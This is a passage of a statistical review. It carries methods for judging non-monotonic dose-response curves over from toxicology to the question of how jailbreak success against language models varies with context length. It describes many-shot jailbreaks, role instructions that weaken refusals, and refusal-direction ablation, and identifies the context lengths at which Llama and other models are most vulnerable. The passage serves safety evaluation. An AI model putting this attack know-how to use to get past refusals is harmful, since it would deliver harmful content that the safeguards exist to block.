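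The sharpest disagreement over method concerns the rats' mammary glands. University researchers used a formula with a sudden step between 25 and 250 µg/kg and reported a non-monotonic effect on the glands' structure. More and colleagues objected that the researchers appeared to have placed the step there because of how the data looked. They reanalyzed the results using p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Scientists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. One measurement differed significantly between dose groups (p = 0.03), but only because of the 25 µg/kg group, and neither a straight line (p = 0.76) nor a quadratic curve (p = 0.23) showed a significant trend. A flexible curve became significant only when it had so many bends that it was fitting noise.

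NIEHS (2021), the U.S. environmental health institute that helped run the project, acknowledged that the core and university authors had not reached agreement. *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health*, a review from June 2026, still treats the matter as open and recommends judging each chemical and each effect separately.

Although EFSA doubted the shape of the curves, it did not consider BPA safe. In 2023, it published a *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* from BPA and cut its limit for daily intake by a factor of 20,000. Other agencies disagreed, and vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues examine the dispute in *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies*.

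### A decision tree for claimed reversals

Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015), in *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*, proposed a five-step procedure for deciding which claimed reversals are reliable enough to use in risk assessment.

1. Rate the quality of the study on the Klimisch scale, which has four categories, and set aside studies in the bottom two.
2. Count the doses. There must be more than three, including the control.
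3. If the published data are detailed enough, test statistically whether the curve reverses, and accept the reversal if p is below 0.05.
4. If they are not, score the curve from the published summary.
5. Look for a biological mechanism. If experiments support one, the curve is ready for use. Otherwise, it remains a suspected reversal that needs more work.

The score in step 4 comes from an older scheme for one kind of reversal, in which a low dose has the opposite effect to a high dose.

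| Feature of the curve | Points |
|---|---|
| Doses tested below the point where the response crosses the control level | 1 each, up to 5 |
| Experimenters located that point | 1 |
| Doses that differ significantly from the control | 2 for one, 4 for two, 8 for three, 16 for four or more |
| Result reproduced | 3 |
| Size of the response | 0.5 to 4 for each dose |

A total above 12 counts as moderately plausible, and one above 20 as highly plausible. Four significant doses alone are therefore enough for a moderate rating, while reproducing the result adds only 3 points, so the scheme favors one large experiment over two smaller ones that agree. Lagarde and colleagues also acknowledge that the first two rows suit only curves that return fully to the control level, and many do not.

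Lagarde and colleagues scored 148 claimed reversals and rated 82 of them, or 55%, at least moderately plausible. The share was about two-thirds for experiments on cells and about half for those on live animals. These figures do not measure how common reversals are, because the team searched only for papers that claimed one and so could not count experiments that looked at the same effects and found a steady curve. Only 6% of a later collection passed EFSA's six checks. Much of the gap is probably due to EFSA's check for a single outlying dose, which the earlier score did not include.

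Lagarde and colleagues then applied all five steps to 49 claimed reversals for BPA from ten animal studies. Twenty of them, from three studies, scored at least moderate. Only two of the three studies had experimental evidence for a mechanism. In one, on mammary tumors in mice, high doses appeared to kill enough cells to offset the growth that low doses caused. Although this study remained after the five steps, More and colleagues later left it out of their own assessment because it used genetically modified mice and its groups ranged from 37 to 94 animals.

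Zoeller and Vandenberg welcome the decision tree but object to two of its steps. They argue that the Klimisch scale rewards good record-keeping and compliance with official test guidelines, which do not guarantee good science. A laboratory can follow every rule and still let the test chemical contaminate its control animals. They also want specialists in the relevant hormone to judge each study. Three doses plus a control would pass step 2 of Lagarde and colleagues' tree, but Zoeller and Vandenberg consider three doses too few for a firm conclusion about the curve's shape.

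They also object to requiring a mechanism. Finding one can take decades. Scientists still debate how PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals, damage the nervous system, although nobody doubts that they do. Regulators accept monotonic curves without asking for a mechanism, so the decision tree sets a higher standard for reversals.

Some extra caution is reasonable if reversals are rarer than steady curves. But strong, repeated results should be enough to overcome that caution, and the decision tree doesn't allow this. It seems better to treat a mechanism as additional evidence, which matters most when the statistics are weak, as they were for the caffeine data that failed EFSA's third check.

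### Testing for a turning point

An apparent change of direction on a chart is almost no evidence by itself that the true response changes direction. Suppose a chemical has no effect, and the responses measured at four doses differ only by chance. The four values can then fall in any of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equally likely orders, and only two of those are monotonic (always rising or always falling). So 92% of flat curves measured at four doses will appear to change direction. With eight doses, practically all of them will.

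The traditional test is to fit a quadratic curve, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and check whether *c* differs significantly from zero. Lagarde and colleagues accepted a significant *c* as evidence of a reversal. But it shows only that the curve bends, and a curve can bend without reversing. In the invented results below, the failure rate rises and then levels off. The last row gives the best-fitting quadratic, with *x* as the number of doublings from 1k tokens.

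| Context length (tokens) | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 2% | 12% | 17% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Quadratic fit | 3.9% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 18.8% | 20.9% | 21.5% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

The quadratic term is significant (*c* = −0.71, p ≈ 0.003), and the fitted curve peaks at about 32k and then falls, although the measured rate never does. A quadratic cannot level off and stay level, so matching the steep rise on the left forces it to turn down on the right.

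*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) finds the same problem in a published survey of people in creative jobs, whose supervisors rated their creativity. The study concluded that people are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the scale for AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the workers at the bottom, the apparent decline at the top disappeared, although the data there had not changed.

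Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) includes cases in which the quadratic test always gives the wrong answer, such as the curve *y* = log(*x*), which never changes direction. In other cases, the test misses a real U-shape no matter how much data there is. Simonsohn explained this when he introduced an alternative (*Two-lines*, 2017).

1. Choose a breakpoint that divides the low values of *x* from the high ones.
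2. Fit one straight line to the data on each side, without requiring the lines to meet.
3. Conclude that the curve turns only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant.

Each slope estimates only the average trend on its side, so the real curve does not have to consist of straight lines. The lines must not be forced to meet, because a steep trend on one side could then tilt the line on the other, much as it does with a quadratic.

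In the table above, a line through the results from 16k to 128k is flat, so there is no evidence of a turn. On the creativity data, the two-lines test was not significant (p = 0.81). A non-significant result does not prove that a curve is monotonic, though, because if only one or two measurements lie beyond the turning point, the second slope will be too uncertain to reach significance even when the fall is real.

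Simonsohn sets the breakpoint with a procedure he calls "Robin Hood", which moves it so that the weaker line gets more of the data. A reader found a case in which the test gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side of the breakpoint. Simonsohn corrected this by calculating the margins of error without assuming equal noise. Testers of language models need the corrected version because the noise in a measured failure rate depends on the rate itself. The variance of a failure rate *p* measured on *n* requests is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so for the same *n* it is about sixteen times as large at a rate of 20% as at 1%.

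### How repeated testing produces false turns

Suppose an experimenter gives five doses of a harmless chemical, takes 20 measurements and compares every dose with the control, making 100 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about five will be significant by chance, and about four of those will be below the highest dose. Each of the four will look like a response that appears at one dose and disappears at a higher one. Chance alone would therefore produce a long list of effects at single doses, all in different measurements.

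The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05% here. This prevents most false alarms but also hides many real effects. Testing each curve once as a whole, instead of dose by dose, reduces the number of comparisons and hides fewer real effects.

Searching for the best breakpoint creates the same problem less visibly. A researcher who tries every possible breakpoint and keeps the one that fits best has in effect run many tests, even if the report contains only one. The language researcher janhove (2014) warned in *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* that this common procedure finds nonexistent bends more often than its p-values indicate. To correct the p-values, a researcher can simulate many data sets from a curve with no bend, run the same search on each, and count how often a bend appears that is as strong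 as the one in the real data.

An evaluator who tests ten models on four sets of requests has 40 curves to examine. If all 40 rise and then level off, and the evaluator fixes the breakpoint in advance, about 2.5% of them, or one curve, will still show a significant fall by chance.

### Criteria for a length-response curve

The list below adapts toxicologists' criteria to language models by analogy, with the shortest context as the control. A curve should meet the first five criteria before anyone calls its turning point real, and meeting the last two adds confidence.

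1. Only the length changed, and the tester held the rest of the setup fixed.
2. The length grid has at least five lengths, with two or more on each side of the apparent turning point.
3. The rise and the fall are each significant in a test that does not assume a particular shape, after correction for the number of curves and breakpoints examined. If the same requests appear at every length, the test takes this into account.
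4. The turn does not depend on one length. The partial recovery of NemotronGuardV2, the guardrail that flagged more harmful text again in the longest inputs, probably passes, because its detection rate was higher at both 16,000 and 32,000 words than at 4,000.
5. Both changes are large enough to matter, for example because they carry the failure rate above the level an evaluator accepts and back below it.
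6. The turn reappears at a similar length with fresh requests, preferably in another group's experiment.
7. Separate evidence supports an explanation. In particular, the tester has checked whether harmful responses became rarer only because the model could no longer do the task, just as toxicologists check whether a very high dose has simply poisoned the cells.

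## Whether jailbreak success rises and falls with context length

Three sets of published results contain apparent turning points and enough data to test them against these criteria. Most of the turning points don't meet the criteria, usually because the researchers tested only one length beyond them, but a few do. In the clearest case, jailbreaks rarely succeed in the shortest and longest contexts but often succeed in between. The curves that meet the criteria all come from Llama models released in 2024, tested with an instruction written to weaken their refusals.

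### A weak point, a decline and a rebound

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled contexts of up to 128k tokens with examples and then asked one of 50 harmful queries. Their main tests covered three Qwen 2.5 models and three Llama models. Each context opened with a neutral instruction, an instruction that gave the model a role without its usual limits, or an open jailbreak. Most of the experiments used the role instruction. With harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, it gave these success rates:

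| Tokens of examples | None | 0.25k | 0.5k | 1k | 2k | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 21% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 79% | 70% | 45% | 29% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 5% | 26% | 23% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 14% | 36% | 8% | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
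| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 47% | 49% | 34% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 85% |

Kim and colleagues describe three phases in which models are vulnerable at 512 to 1,024 tokens, jailbreak success then declines, and it rebounds near the longest context. Only Llama 3.1 70B clearly goes through all three. The decline is the most common phase, since every model's success rate fell to 4% or less at some length between 4k and 64k tokens. The rebound was large in Llama 3.1 70B and one Qwen model, small in the other two Qwen models, and absent from the two smaller Llamas.

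The early weak point also depends on the instruction. With the neutral instruction, no model's success rate exceeded 10% at any length up to 64k. At 128k the rate jumped to 92% for Qwen 7B, 78% for Llama 70B and 22% for Qwen 14B. These curves stay level and then rise, with no turning point. The rates start low partly because Kim and colleagues kept only queries that models had refused under this instruction with no examples.

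Qwen 7B is an exception even with the role instruction. Its early rise from 10% to 21% could easily be chance, which leaves only the jump at 128k. With the open jailbreak, however, the success rate was 97% with no examples, 0% at 16k tokens and 97% again at 128k. Testing only the shortest and longest contexts would have suggested that this jailbreak nearly always works on the model.

### What fifty queries can show

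The researchers repeated each test with the examples in five random orders. Their error bars show the standard deviation across those runs, which is exactly zero at many points. All five runs used the same 50 queries, so the error bars don't show how much the rate might change with a different 50. With 50 queries, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and a measured rate of 10% has a margin of about 8 points. A result of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

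The judge, GPT-4o, also adds some error. It was right about 96% of the time in a check on 500 samples. At that rate, about two of every 50 verdicts would be wrong.

The early peak for Llama 3.1 8B is too small to be reliable given these doubts. The attack succeeded on one query with no examples, five with two examples, and none with four. Suppose the rise from one to five came from four queries changing from refusal to success and none changing the other way. If the two lengths were equally risky, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, so all four would go the same way 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. The same calculation for the fall from five to zero gives 6.25%. Neither change is statistically significant, and any changes in the opposite direction would weaken the evidence further.

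For Llama 70B, the number of successes rose from about 2 to 24 and then fell to zero, which chance cannot explain. A common test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error to get a *z* score:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the average of the two rates and *n* is the number of queries at each length. The score is 5.2 for the rise and 5.7 for the fall, both above 1.96, which corresponds to the usual 5% threshold.

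The appendix tables contain 108 different curves for these six models, so a higher threshold is appropriate. Dividing the 5% significance level by 108 raises the required score to about 3.5. Allowing for a choice of any two lengths on any curve, about 6,000 possible comparisons, raises it to about 4.5. Llama 70B's early peak exceeds both thresholds.

The choice of examples adds further uncertainty at the shortest lengths. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues filled the context with copies of a single harmful example. After one copy, the success rate for Llama 70B averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs, apparently because each run used a different example. In the main experiment, the near-zero error bars suggest that the runs shared the same first one or two examples, so the height of an early peak may depend heavily on those examples. The evidence that a peak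 exists is stronger for Llama 70B, since one also appeared with longer harmful examples (61%) and with harmless ones (90%).

### Whether tokens or shots matter more

To separate tokens from shots, the researchers filled the same 128k tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones.

| Tokens per example | Qwen 7B, 128 examples | Qwen 7B, 128k tokens | Llama 70B, 128 examples | Llama 70B, 128k tokens |
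|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 92% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| About 250 | 4% | 87% | 4% | 85% |
| About 64 | 2% | 64% | 68% | 80% |

The rebound in jailbreak success follows the number of tokens. With 128 examples, the success rate against Qwen 7B ranged from 2% to 92%, depending on how long the examples were. At 128k tokens, the rate was high in all three cases.

The decline follows neither measure. After an early peak, the success rate for Llama 70B first fell below 10% at 4k tokens with long examples and at 2k with medium ones. With short examples, it was still 54% at 16k and never fell below 20% after its peak. Kim and colleagues say the density of examples affects only when the decline begins, but a tester needs to know that to find the range of context lengths where safety fails.

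Their results for Llama 70B cast doubt on their further conclusion that context length is the main factor in an attack's success and that content matters little. At the longest length, the success rate was 15% after ordinary essays, 33% after harmless questions and answers, 85% after harmful ones, and 95% after meaningless Latin, although these four contexts differed in length by less than 2%.

### Safe at both ends, unsafe in the middle

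The essays provide the best evidence of a turning point, because the tester lengthened the context only with ordinary prose and kept the opening role instruction and the 50 queries the same.

| Context length (tokens) | 0.5k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 21% | 86% | 91% | 79% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 22% | 30% | 44% | 33% | 14% | 6% | 0% |

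Llama 8B's failure rate reached 44% at context lengths between 0.5k and 128k tokens, but an evaluator who tested only at those two lengths and accepted failure rates up to 5% would have passed the model. Llama 70B's rate at 128k exceeded that limit, but it was only about a sixth of the highest rate measured for that model.

Both curves have three tested lengths before the peak and four after it, and both would still rise and then fall without the 8k result. For Llama 8B, the score is 4.7 for the rise and 5.3 for the fall. These scores treat the two lengths being compared as separate samples, although both used the same queries. In the worst case, where as many queries as possible changed in the opposite direction, the scores would drop to 4.1 and 4.7, still above the 3.5 needed to correct for 108 curves.

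Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new queries, although meaningless Latin text gave Llama 8B a similar curve with a peak of 42% at 16k. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the models could still do harmless tasks at 128k. Their judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted garbled text as safe. Lost ability could therefore explain some of the fall in jailbreak success, but it would not cast doubt on the high rates at 4k to 16k.

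The same tables show another range of context lengths, in the middle of the window, where jailbreaks succeed more often. When all the harmful examples came from one topic, jailbreaks of Llama 3.2 3B succeeded most often at 256 examples, or 30k to 40k tokens, for four of the six topics. Averaged over all six, the success rate was 26% with 128 examples, 67% with 256, 26% with 512 and zero with the longest context. When the examples came from mixed topics, the rate at 32k tokens was only 6%. The paper mentions that results differ by topic at specific lengths but does not treat this as evidence of a turning point.

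The single-topic curves are also jagged. When the examples were about privacy, success fell from 84% with four examples to zero with eight, then reached 100% with 256. A tester who doubles the length at each step could miss such swings between the tested lengths. The curve for adult content is easier to interpret. It rose from 6% with no examples to 86% at about 32k tokens, was still 71% at about 64k, and ended at zero.

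An appendix reports results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model whose safety filters the researchers could switch off. With harmful examples, the jailbreak success rate rose from 14% to 46% at four examples, fell to 21% at 256, and ended at 31%. If each figure is based on 50 queries, the z-score is 3.5 for the rise, 2.7 for the fall, and only 1.2 for the final recovery. With essays, the rate rose from 16% to 49% and then fell below 1%. These results therefore give some support for a rise and fall but almost none for a rebound. Several of the reported rates are impossible with a full set of 50 queries and five runs, so some responses are probably missing.

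### A drop after 64 shots

A larger set of requests gives a more precise test of the decline. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested plain many-shot jailbreaking and a strengthened version of it on several open-weight models, using all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Shots | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 0.6% | 3.1% | 16.2% | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
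| Strengthened version | 0.6% | 20.2% | 42.7% | 61.3% | 74.2% | 57.7% |

Both curves peak at 64 shots and then drop, and Ma and colleagues note that success does not always increase with more shots. But the two drops are very different as evidence.

In the plain version, the number of successful requests fell from 234 to 218. The average success rate is 0.435, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.435 × 0.565/520) = 0.031. The success rate also fell by 0.031, which gives *z* = 1.0. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three.

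In the strengthened version, the number fell from 386 to 300. The rate dropped by 0.165. With an average rate of 0.66, the standard error is 0.029, so *z* = 5.6. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in 100 million tries.

These calculations ignore the fact that the same requests appear at both lengths. A paired test uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If *b* requests succeeded only at 64 shots and *c* only at 128, then

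*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The published totals give *b* − *c* but not *b* + *c*, the number of requests that changed outcome. For the plain version, *b* − *c* is 16, and *z* could be anywhere from 0.75 to 4.0. The drop is significant only if no more than 66 requests changed outcome, which seems unlikely because the researchers drew new examples for every attempt. For the strengthened version, *b* − *c* is 86 and at most 354 requests can have changed outcome, so *z* is at least 4.6 and the drop is significant however the outcomes are paired.

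The scoring rule is a more serious complication. Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. Their reported success rate fell from 74% at 64 shots to 58% at 128 shots, but the success rate per attempt could have risen. Suppose that at 64 shots every attempt had a 36% chance of success, so about 74% of requests succeeded at least once. Suppose that at 128 shots, 58% of requests succeeded every time and the others never did. The success rate per attempt would then have risen from 36% to 58%. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the scoring rule alone could create a turning point. Publishing the success rate per attempt would show whether it did.

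The researchers also tried several positions for their changes to the examples and reported the best result. Picking the highest of four noisy results would add about two points here, so this can't explain a drop of more than 16 points.

Ma and colleagues tested six versions of the attack on Llama 8B, using both AdvBench and the 400 requests in HarmBench. In all 12 comparisons, success was lower at 128 shots than at 64. This is much weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments, because the versions share a model, requests and some of the same changes to the attack. On HarmBench, the drop was again statistically significant for the strengthened version (*z* = 2.7) but not for the plain one (*z* = 0.8).

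The main weakness of the strengthened curve is that it has only one length beyond its peak, 128 shots. An accident at that length, such as an unlucky batch of examples, would look the same as a real decline. More and colleagues point out that a statistical test on one study ignores similar findings in independent studies, which would make chance a less likely explanation. There is one such finding here. The 2026 experiments with a single refusal placed after the request went up to 256 shots, and the undefended Llama 8B again did worst at 64.

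Kim and colleagues tested the same model with harmful examples and found a small peak in success at two shots and no successes at 64, where Ma and colleagues found a 45% success rate. The two groups used different examples, requests, judges and scoring rules. A turning point at 64 shots is therefore not a fixed property of Llama 8B that testers can rely on.

Whether attack success appears to peak and then fall as shots are added can depend on the scoring method. Ma and colleagues scored every response twice, once with a judge model and once by searching for common refusal phrases. For Qwen 2.5 7B on AdvBench, the success rate of plain many-shot attacks rose at every step when scored by the judge model, reaching 11.0% at 128 shots. When scored by the phrase search, it peaked at 46.0% at 32 shots and fell to 34.6% at 128, a significant drop (*z* = 3.7). Qwen often gave harmless answers loosely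 related to the request, and the phrase search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

### Why three lengths are too few

Fu and colleagues' experiment with implied requests covers newer models but only three context lengths: no added text, 16k and 64k. It includes 15 models and three ways of implying a request, which gives 45 series of safe rates across the three lengths. In 21 of these series, the safe rate changes direction as context grows, and in 18 of those 21 it is lowest at 16k.

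Finding 21 series that change direction does not show that jailbreak success rises and falls with context length. Three values that differ only by chance change direction two times in three, so we would expect about 30 of the 45 series to do so by chance alone.

Noise could explain why 18 of the 21 series turn at their least safe point. Noise around a flat line would produce high and low turns equally often, but the average safe rate fell sharply between no added text and 16k and then hardly moved. Noise around a curve like that produces many false low points at 16k and few false high points. The safe rate fell between no added text and 16k in 37 of the series. From 16k to 64k, it rose in 18 of those 37, fell further in 17 and stayed the same in two, which is about what coin tosses would produce.

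One of these reversals disappeared when the researchers collected more data. With 100 requests split into three linked statements, MiniMax-M2 responded safely 69%, 50% and 56% of the time at the three lengths. With all 520 AdvBench requests, the figures were 63.8%, 48.2% and 46.5%. The larger experiment covered three models, and the safe rate fell at every step in all nine series.

For two of those models, a separate test of how far apart the statements were adds results at 1k and 4k. Combining the two experiments gives five lengths:

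| Share of safe responses | No added text | 1k | 4k | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 77% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 89% | 76% | 75% | 67% | 48% |

These two length-response curves are the most complete in the work, and both show risk rising steadily with length. A test at 64k would therefore have found the worst of the five results.

GPT-5.1 is the strongest candidate for a real reversal, as it was least safe at 16k for all three ways of implying a request. Across all three, 217 of 300 responses (72%) were safe with no added text, 150 (50%) at 16k and 184 (61%) at 64k. The fall is clear (*z* = 5.6). The recovery has *z* = 2.8 (*p* = 0.005).

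That would be convincing for a model chosen in advance, but GPT-5.1 stands out because it had the largest recovery of the 15 models. Correcting for 15 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033, and the p-value for GPT-5.1's recovery is slightly above that.

The 300 responses are not independent either, since each of the 100 requests appears three times. In the larger experiment, the published margins of error for pooled results are up to about a fifth wider than they would be if the responses were independent. A correction of that size would lower the score for the recovery from 2.8 to about 2.3. However, the same requests appear at each length, so a paired test might raise the score, but the published totals are not enough to run one.

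GPT-5.2, the next model from the same developer, shows the same pattern, with 255, 212 and 235 safe responses (*z* = 2.2 for the recovery). Two related models with the same low point are a good reason for a follow-up test with new requests and lengths such as 4k, 8k and 32k, but they are not yet evidence of a turning point. Under Lagarde and colleagues' decision tree, results from only three doses, including the control, are inconclusive whatever the statistics show.

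### Which turning points pass

The table applies the criteria to the main candidates. The first score compares the start of the curve with its turning point, and the second compares the turning point with the lowest or highest result after it. For the rebound, the first score covers the fall from the early peak.

| Curve | Source | First change (*z*) | Second change (*z*) | Lengths beyond the turn | Result |
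|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, essays | Kim and colleagues | 8.9 up | 7.7 down | 4 | Passes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, essays | Kim and colleagues | 4.7 up | 5.3 down | 4 | Passes |
| Llama 3.2 3B, examples of adult content | Kim and colleagues | 8.0 up | 8.7 down | 2 | Passes, with a reservation |
| Llama 3.1 70B, early peak with harmful examples | Kim and colleagues | 5.2 up | 5.7 down | 8 | Passes, with a reservation |
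| Llama 3.1 70B, rebound with harmful examples | Kim and colleagues | 5.7 down | 8.1 up | 1 | Fails: too few lengths |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strengthened many-shot | Ma and colleagues | 24.5 up | 5.6 down | 1 | Fails: too few lengths |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain many-shot | Ma and colleagues | 17.1 up | 1.0 down | 1 | Fails: drop not significant |
| GPT-5.1, implied requests | Fu and colleagues | 5.6 down | 2.8 up | 1 | Fails: three lengths, recovery not significant |

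The tester lengthened those contexts by adding harmful examples, so the number of examples and the number of tokens grew together. The curve therefore cannot show which of them caused the turn. The essay curves do not have this problem.

The evidence for the rebound falls short for a different reason than the evidence for the plain many-shot drop. The rebound is far too large to be sampling error, and it appeared in Llama 70B with many kinds of examples. But the main experiment tested no context lengths between 64k and 128k. With examples about cybersecurity alone, the success rate for Llama 70B was 10% at about 80k tokens and 98% at about 126k. The rate might climb gradually between those two lengths, or it might jump only when the context window is nearly full. A developer could avoid a late jump by setting a slightly lower limit on context length, but that might not prevent a gradual climb.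 Tests at 96k and 112k would show which pattern is correct.

### How the turns fit with the steady rise

These results don't refute the power law that Anil and colleagues found in 2024, because that law applies to contexts filled with examples, and the two clearest turning points come from contexts with no examples.

Even with harmful examples, the probability of a prepared answer can keep rising while attacks almost never succeed. Kim and colleagues measured both for Llama 3.1 8B. As they added examples, the answer's negative log-likelihood fell steadily, as the power law predicts, but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range, which is why they chose to report success rates. A smooth likelihood curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the success rate is rising or monotonic.

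Adding more harmful examples does not always make attacks more successful. Success rose with the number of examples for Claude 2.0, up to 205 shots, and for Llama 8B in the tests by Ma and colleagues, up to 64. But the success rate against Llama 70B under the role instruction fell from an early peak of 49% to almost nothing as the number of examples grew. That test also had a different starting point, because the role instruction had already weakened the model's refusals before the first example.

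Forecasts from short contexts can therefore be too high or too low. Extending the strengthened curve for Llama 8B from 64 to 128 shots would have given a success rate above 74%, but the actual rate was 58%. An overestimate like this errs on the side of caution. With the neutral instruction, Llama 70B had success rates between 0% and 6% at every length up to 64k, so a forecast from those figures would have missed the rise to 78% at 128k.

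## Why a safety curve might change direction

A reported turning point is more credible if its cause is known, and a tester who knows the cause can predict where others will appear. In biology, turning points usually occur because two processes with opposite effects act over different dose ranges. Language models may work similarly. Researchers have suggested several such processes, but nobody appears to have confirmed which of them produced the turning points in published jailbreak curves.

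### Two opposing processes

Low doses of androgen (male sex hormone) stimulate the growth of LNCaP cells, a laboratory line of human prostate cancer, and high doses inhibit it. The cells stop growing when they get too little androgen. In the experiments in *Titration of Androgen Signaling*, they grew fastest at 10 to 30 picomolar of a synthetic androgen and far more slowly at higher doses. According to *Emerging therapies to overcome antiandrogen resistance and beyond in lethal prostate cancer*, doses of at least 1,000 picomolar strongly inhibit growth because they stop cells from dividing and kill some of them.

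In the 51 studies that Lagarde and colleagues reviewed, the most common explanation for a reversal was that the chemical acts on two types of receptor, though the experimenters offered no explanation in 20 of the studies. The chemical binds easily to one type, which produces the effect, and less easily to the other, which opposes it. *In vitro bioassay as a predictor of in vivo response* describes the same mechanism and cites proof of it for estrogen's control of an enzyme in the rat aorta.

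An invented example shows how this produces a peak. At dose *d*, suppose the net effect is

100*d*/(1 + *d*) − 100*d*/(100 + *d*)

Each term is the percentage of one receptor type that the chemical occupies. The chemical occupies half of the stimulating receptors at a dose of 1 and half of the opposing ones at a dose of 100.

| Dose | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 9 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
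| Opposition | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| Net effect | 9 | 49 | 82 | 49 | 9 |

Both processes grow steadily with dose, but the difference between them peaks at a dose of 10, the square root of 1 × 100, so an experimenter who stopped there would see the difference only rise.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on how 18 language models handle long inputs, describes a similar case. The researchers asked models to copy a list that repeated one word and contained a single different word. GPT-4 Turbo tended to write too many words for lists of 50 to 250 words and too few for lists longer than about 500, so its score peaked at around 500.

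### Weaker refusals and failing ability

To give a harmful response, a model must both fail to refuse and be able to do what the request asks. Suppose that refusals weaken with context length and that ability also declines. Multiplying the two shares in this invented example gives the rate of harmful responses:

| Context length (tokens) | 1k | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests not refused | 2% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
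| Share of those the model can fulfill | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Harmful responses | 2% | 14% | 32% | 24% | 8% |

The model refuses less often at every step, but someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that it gets safer after 32k.

Direct evidence shows that a model's internal tendency to refuse can weaken with length. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the "refusal direction". Removing this direction raised the model's compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions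 from 94% to 1%.

They then had the model write 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning about a puzzle, and cut text from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest about 1,000 tokens long. The puzzle and the instruction at the start stayed the same. At the last token of each version, they calculated the refusal component

*R* = *h* · *v*

where *h* is the activation and *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A higher *R* means a stronger signal to refuse. For harmful instructions, *R* fell as the reasoning grew longer, most strongly in the later stages of the model's computation. For harmless instructions it hardly changed, so the fall was not just a general drift in activations. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same pattern between 1k and 8k tokens, the longest the researchers' hardware allowed.

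The model's attention also shifted, with the ratio of attention on the harmful instruction to attention on the puzzle text falling from 0.190 at 1k tokens to 0.158 at 4k. Zhao and colleagues call the overall effect "refusal dilution", but simple dilution by extra reasoning would reduce attention to both passages in the same proportion and leave this ratio unchanged. Something must have drawn attention away from the instruction in particular. Disabling six of the attention components with this pattern reduced *R* more than disabling six at random.

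If the refusal signal only weakened, the failure rate would keep rising, so a change in direction requires a second process. The measurement also covers only reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. Reasoning about the request may improve safety, since GPT-oss-120b was safer at 64k tokens with high reasoning effort in the experiment by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues.

An obvious candidate for the second process is the model's loss of ability as the context grows. Under the strengthened attack, OpenChat 3.6 8B, one of the smaller models that Ma and colleagues tested, fulfilled 99% of the AdvBench requests at 64 shots but produced gibberish with more shots. If a judge counted gibberish as safe, the attack's measured success rate would drop from 99% to almost zero.

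Ability can also drop well before the end of the window. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.556 to 0.302 at about 43% of its maximum length, or 55,000 tokens, and did not recover. The study used texts at their natural lengths to avoid artifacts from padding, so the long and short samples differed in more than length. But a large loss of ability does not guarantee fewer harmful responses. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, jailbreaks with harmful examples succeeded against the same model 87% of the time at 128k tokens.

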